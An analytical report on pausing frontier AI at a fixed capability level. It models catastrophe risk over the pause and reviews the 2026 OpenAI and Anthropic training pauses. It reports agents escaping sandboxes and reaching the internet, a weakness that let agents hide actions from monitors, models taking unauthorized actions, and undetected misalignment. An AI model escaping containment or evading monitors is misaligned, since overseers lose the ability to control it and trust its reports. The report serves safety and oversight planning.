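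Kokotajlo is less optimistic about Plan A. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent, which leaves at most about an 85 percent chance of a great future, compared with his colleague's 95 percent. The gap may come partly from different assumptions. The 95 percent applies to a plan that goes well for ten years, but the team thinks about half of such agreements would fail or become impaired in that time. If the half that held led to a great future 95 percent of the time, and the other half did no better than the crude slowdown, the overall chance would be 72.5 percent.

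The authors also doubt that governments will adopt the plan. Friedman reports that individual authors give it a 3 to 15 percent chance, while 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. The chance of adoption matters when deciding which hold to campaign for, though not when judging which is best once governments have agreed to one. One of the critics who prefer Plan S thinks it is much easier to achieve.

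People also disagree about which outcomes are acceptable. Another critic thinks that if Plan A avoids extinction, it will almost certainly end in permanent disempowerment, with AI systems controlling nearly everything and humanity surviving on a tiny share. This critic prefers Plan S even though it may be slightly worse at preventing extinction. If a permanent loss of power to AI counts as a catastrophe, the critic's estimate of the risk under Plan A is close to 100 percent, while Kokotajlo's is 15 percent.

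## Reviewing a hold when its risk is unknown or changing

Planners choose the capability level and length of a hold using estimates made before it starts. During the hold, the yearly hazard can change even though capability stays fixed, and each year of operation provides new evidence about its size.

Modest yearly changes in the hazard add up over a decade. A hazard that stays at 1 percent a year gives a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years. If the hazard starts at 1 percent, that chance rises to 35 percent when the hazard grows by 30 percent a year and falls to 3 percent when it shrinks by 30 percent a year.

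### Why the same systems become more or less dangerous

A model's capabilities depend partly on what people connect it to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as critical in cybersecurity because, "with the right tools and access", it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. During a hold, people would keep building tools and learning to write better instructions, so a model could become dangerous without any further training. They might also give it longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that a model working on a problem for a long time has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

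More copies would be running, too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that engineers would keep making models cheaper to run even if all training stopped. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months whatever the regulator does. If developers used all of it to run held models, they could run four times as many copies after one year and sixteen times as many after two.

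A hold also leaves old flaws in the software around the models. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws that let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The hazard falls if a developer finds such a flaw first, and rises if an attacker or a misaligned agent does.

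People may also become less careful. If staff get one alarm a day and 1 in 1,000 is real, they would go almost three years, on average, between real alarms, and would find it hard to treat every alarm as urgent. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking tests continue after an alarm, before any such fatigue could have built up.

Developers can reduce the risk by watching held models more closely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that the company extended after the Hugging Face attack. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system uses roughly 20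 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors, so a fixed number of chips can run about a sixth fewer copies, which reduces exposure a little further.

Safety training can help too. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41 percent of requests, while Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent. But Astra is a new model, and a hold would allow this kind of improvement only if developers could retrain models without making them more capable.

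Making the held systems safer can slow the research that justifies the hold. Starting in early April 2026, Anthropic moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security work. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying that this took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary. Such an effort lowers h but can also lower m for a time.

### When the rate is uncertain

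Suppose planners think the hazard is equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 10 percent a year. The chance of catastrophe over ten years is 4.9 percent at the low rate and 63.2 percent at the high one, so the overall chance is the average of the two, 34 percent. Averaging the rates instead gives 5.25 percent a year, which would overstate the ten-year chance as 41 percent.

The two methods give different answers because a catastrophe can happen only once. At the high rate it would probably happen early, so later years would add little to the cumulative risk. The answers are almost the same for a single year but differ more over longer periods.

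Quiet years also change the estimate. The chance of ten quiet years is 95 percent at the low rate and 37 percent at the high one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the high rate is the true one falls from 50 percent to 0.37/(0.95 + 0.37), or 28 percent. The expected hazard for the next year is the average of the two rates, weighted by their new probabilities:

| Quiet years so far | Chance that the rate is 10% | Expected hazard next year |
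|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.25% |
| 1 | 48% | 5.02% |
| 5 | 38% | 4.14% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.15% |
| 20 | 13% | 1.74% |

In this example, the planners' knowledge of the rate has changed, but the true rate is the same as on the first day, so the systems are no safer.

This kind of learning is too slow to justify a hold that looks doubtful at the start. In the earlier worked example (A = 0.357, m = 0.2), the best hold at a known rate of 5.25 percent lasts a year and a half. If the rate is instead uncertain in this way, the best hold lasts two years and the total risk is 29 percent.

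An investigation that revealed the true rate would be far more useful. Planners would then hold for 13 years if the rate were low and not at all if it were high, and the average total risk would fall to 19 percent. Even if the investigation took the first year of the hold, the average would be only 21 percent. Finding out how dangerous the held systems are can therefore reduce risk more than choosing the length of the hold well.

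### What a quiet record can hide

Ten years without human extinction seems to be evidence for the lower hazard rate, at least for planners who wrote down both rates before the hold began, because people were more likely to survive at that rate. The opposing argument is that anyone reviewing the hold would find no extinction, since otherwise nobody would be there to look, so the record is not evidence about extinction risk and the expected hazard stays at 5.25 percent. A cautious reviewer could check whether the decision would be the same at 5.25 percent and at 3.15 percent, the expected hazard if survival counts as evidence. The problem is smaller for catastrophes that leave people alive to record them, such as a permanent seizure of power.

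A quiet record is also no evidence against a fault that stays dormant. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the models have a fault that does nothing until some unusual event sets it off, and that the two steady rates share the other 95 percent equally. Ten quiet years raise the chance of the dormant fault to 7.4 percent, because such a fault would produce quiet years, while the steady rates make them less likely.

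Serious faults can get past tests, as two cases from the summer of 2026 showed. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models later showed. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve within its permitted scope. OpenAI's long-running model also failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not covered.

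Past years are a guide to next year only if conditions stay similar. If the hazard is proportional to the number of copies running, and twice as many will run next year as ran on average over the ten years without trouble, the expected hazard for next year is 6.3 percent, which is higher than it was before the hold began.

### Monthly ceilings and total budgets

The AI Futures Project gives an example ceiling of a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per company per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run an 11 percent risk, and three such companies would together run a 30 percent risk.

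The project derived this figure for a short and dangerous period, the 18-month advance to top-expert level, and assumed that regulation lowered the risk to about 40 percent. A 40 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or close to 1 percent per company per month for three companies. If the three companies stayed at that rate through a five-year hold, the risk would be 83 percent.

The AI Futures Project itself calls the limit of 1 percent a month "enormously high". It works out to about 1 in 73,000 per hour, while the US aviation regulator allows a 1 in 1 billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But the project thinks even 1 percent could be extremely hard to achieve while AI is advancing so fast.

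Gan's scenario has a hazard ceiling of 0.0492 a month for three companies together. A year at that ceiling would carry a 45 percent risk, and the 30 months the scenario allows for development would carry 77 percent. The simulated risk is much lower, at 8 percent or less when developers put all their spare computing power into safety research, because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. A hold might not have this advantage, because if planners choose the highest capability the ceiling allows, the hazard starts at the ceiling and stays there until research or better security lowers it.

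A total budget would limit the probability of catastrophe directly, as Gan points out. If a government accepts a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the budget is a cumulative hazard of 0.105. One company at the 1 percent limit would use that up in ten and a half months, and three companies would use it up in three and a half. At Gan's ceiling, the budget would last just over two months.

The budget has to cover the hazard after the hold as well as during it. Otherwise developers could meet the budget by ending the hold early and moving on to stronger systems before they know how to make them safe. In the worked example, with a constant hazard of 3 percent a year, the total hazard is at least 0.28 however long the hold lasts, so no length would meet a budget of 0.105. Planners could meet that budget only by getting the yearly hazard below about 0.6 percent, making research more productive,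 or reducing the later danger in some other way.

A monthly ceiling is still useful alongside a budget. With only a budget, a developer could use up the whole 0.105 in a single month, leaving no time to notice and correct a problem.

Both limits depend on a hazard that nobody can yet measure. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, several outside assessors would estimate each company's future risk, and the regulator would use a weighted average. Suppose three assessors put a company's risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent a month. With equal weights the average is 1.9 percent, which exceeds the limit. Without the third assessor it is 0.3 percent, well within the limit. The choice of assessors could therefore matter more than anything the company does, and the project expects companies to pressure the assessors. It also notes that METR's existing risk report gives no numerical estimates.

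Assessors would also have to agree on what they are estimating. A takeover could happen in many steps, from a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data centre to the death of a billion people. The project prefers to count an early step, because governments may have lost the power to respond by the later ones, but it recognizes that people may disagree about which step to use.

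The think tank CFG compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, and found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk and developers must show that they meet it. Government and outside bodies then inspect the developers repeatedly. The 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set the limits for AI on their own. It remains unclear what the limits should be.

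### A yearly review

A review of a hold could have three steps:

1. Estimate the current hazard from accidents, weight theft, insider misuse and undetected misalignment.
2. Compare the hazard that the held systems would add next year with the later hazard that next year's research would remove.
3. Decide whether to continue unchanged, resume development, run fewer copies, or switch to weaker systems.

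The people who estimate the risk should not also run the hold. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a separate team to calculate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint in development. It also recommends writing detailed plans in advance for events such as a theft of model weights or the discovery of an unacceptable risk. A hold has no new models to serve as checkpoints, so reviewers would need fixed dates. Because conditions can change a great deal within a year, they could also agree on signals that trigger an early review, such as a doubling in the number of copies or a drop in the share of activity that the developers monitor.

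Suppose reviewers meet three years into the hold in the worked example. Research has reduced the hazard ahead from 0.357 to 0.196, and another year would remove 0.035 more. Planners had expected a yearly hazard of 3 percent, but many more copies are now running, so the new estimate is 5 percent: 2 percentage points from accidents, 1 from theft, 0.5 from insider misuse and 1.5 from undetected misalignment. All these figures are invented, as are those for weaker systems in the table.

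| Choice for next year | Hazard added | Later hazard removed | Change in total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 0.050 | 0.035 | +0.015 |
| Resume development now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run half as many copies | 0.033 | 0.035 | −0.003 |
| Switch to weaker systems (hazard 1%, yield 0.1) | 0.010 | 0.019 | −0.009 |

If the only choices were to continue or resume, the reviewers should resume. But they could also halve the number of copies, which would halve the danger from accidents and misalignment and leave the danger from theft and insider misuse unchanged. The hold would then be worth continuing for about another 11 months, provided the cuts fall on customers and not on safety research. If losing those copies reduced the research yield from 0.2 to 0.15, resuming would be better.

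Continuing the hold with weaker systems is the best option in this example, even though they halve the research yield. The hold could usefully continue for almost seven more years, and the total risk from the time of the review would be 15 percent, compared with 18 percent for resuming at once.

The last two choices answer part of the argument against long holds, whose first premise is that the held systems stay in use and so add hazard every year. Developers can choose how many systems to run and how capable those systems are, and a rising hazard may be a reason to use less AI rather than to build stronger AI. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about a developer that catches its models trying to pass on their own goals to their successors. It says that slowing down would probably help, but that the developer should withdraw the misaligned model and wait for a good remedy.

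Switching back to a weaker model would remove only some of the danger. The stronger model's weights would still exist, and someone could steal them unless the developer deleted them or moved them to very secure storage. Every developer would have to make the same cuts. Businesses that depended on the stronger systems would object, and a hospital or power company might not be able to switch quickly.

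Developers could start by making the change only where it reduces risk most. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research, which would delay when AI could sabotage that research. During a hold, this rule would soon have no effect because all the models would be older than that. As an alternative, the project mentions limiting the capability of models allowed to do AI research, and that limit would keep working.

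When continuing the hold and resuming development seem about equally risky, reviewers have some reason to continue the hold. They can still resume next year, but a resumption would be much harder to reverse once stronger systems exist.

### Mistakes in deciding whether to continue

A hold with a 3 percent annual risk of catastrophe has a 14 percent cumulative risk over five years. If no catastrophe has happened by then, having run that risk does not make the next year more dangerous. The decision at year five depends only on the risk still to come. The past years matter only for what we can learn from them about the annual rate and for any lasting danger they left, such as stolen weights.

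A total budget can encourage this mistake because it counts the risk that developers have already taken. If the rule is to resume development when the budget runs out, it could replace a small yearly hazard with a much larger one. A better rule would require developers to cut the number of copies or switch to weaker systems. The budget would then prevent governments from repeatedly extending a risky hold, but it wouldn't force them to do something more dangerous.

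Reviewers can also go wrong by comparing the hold with a world that has no risk. Finding that the held systems carry a 3 percent annual risk does not justify ending the hold until someone has estimated the risk of what would follow. Treating a ceiling as an estimate is equally wrong. If the law limits the hazard to 1 percent a month, the actual hazard could still be lower or higher.

The one-year comparison can mislead when a change's benefit comes later. Suppose a security upgrade would stop all research for the first year of a hold but then cut the hazard from 3 percent to 1 percent a year. In that first year, the hold adds 0.03 of hazard and removes nothing, so a reviewer looking only one year ahead would reject the upgrade. But over the best length of hold, the upgrade lowers the total risk in the worked example from 24 to 16 percent.

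### How OpenAI and Anthropic stopped and restarted

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were much narrower than a capability hold. The companies mainly stopped training and testing, and their released models stayed in use. Most of the affected work was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training rewards its successes. The table gives the latest known status of each pause.

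| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | Restarted under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted; some smaller runs were still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days in September | Restarted on 1 October |
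| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Most had restarted by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models by outside organizations | Not stated | No restart date announced by 31 August |

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also briefly stopped its own hacking tests, which had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic used the longer pause in training to build a classifier to monitor training, designed so that models would not learn to evade it. At the end of August, some high-risk training environments still needed human review, and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

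After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more limited form, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume. Safety and alignment work had priority in moving to the more secure systems. The same approach would suit a hold, because reviewers could stop dangerous uses while keeping the research that makes waiting worthwhile.

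The first restart also shows why one review isn't enough. The escape of 20 September, through a configuration error, came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. Before the October restart, it repaired the flaws its test agents had found. According to the company, the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

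On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this. Reviewers should not lower their hazard estimate by a repair's full expected benefit until someone has checked the repair.

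Governments might find it much harder to restart than these companies did. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal online conversation, a contributor to Anima Labs who goes by antra argues that politics would make ending a pause "virtually impossible" and that people could foresee this. Antra also expects developers to evade any ban on training within three or four years, partly because AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is useful to someone who keeps it secret. OpenAI and Anthropic restarted most of their work within weeks, but they had strong commercial reasons to restart and did not need voters or a rival country to agree.
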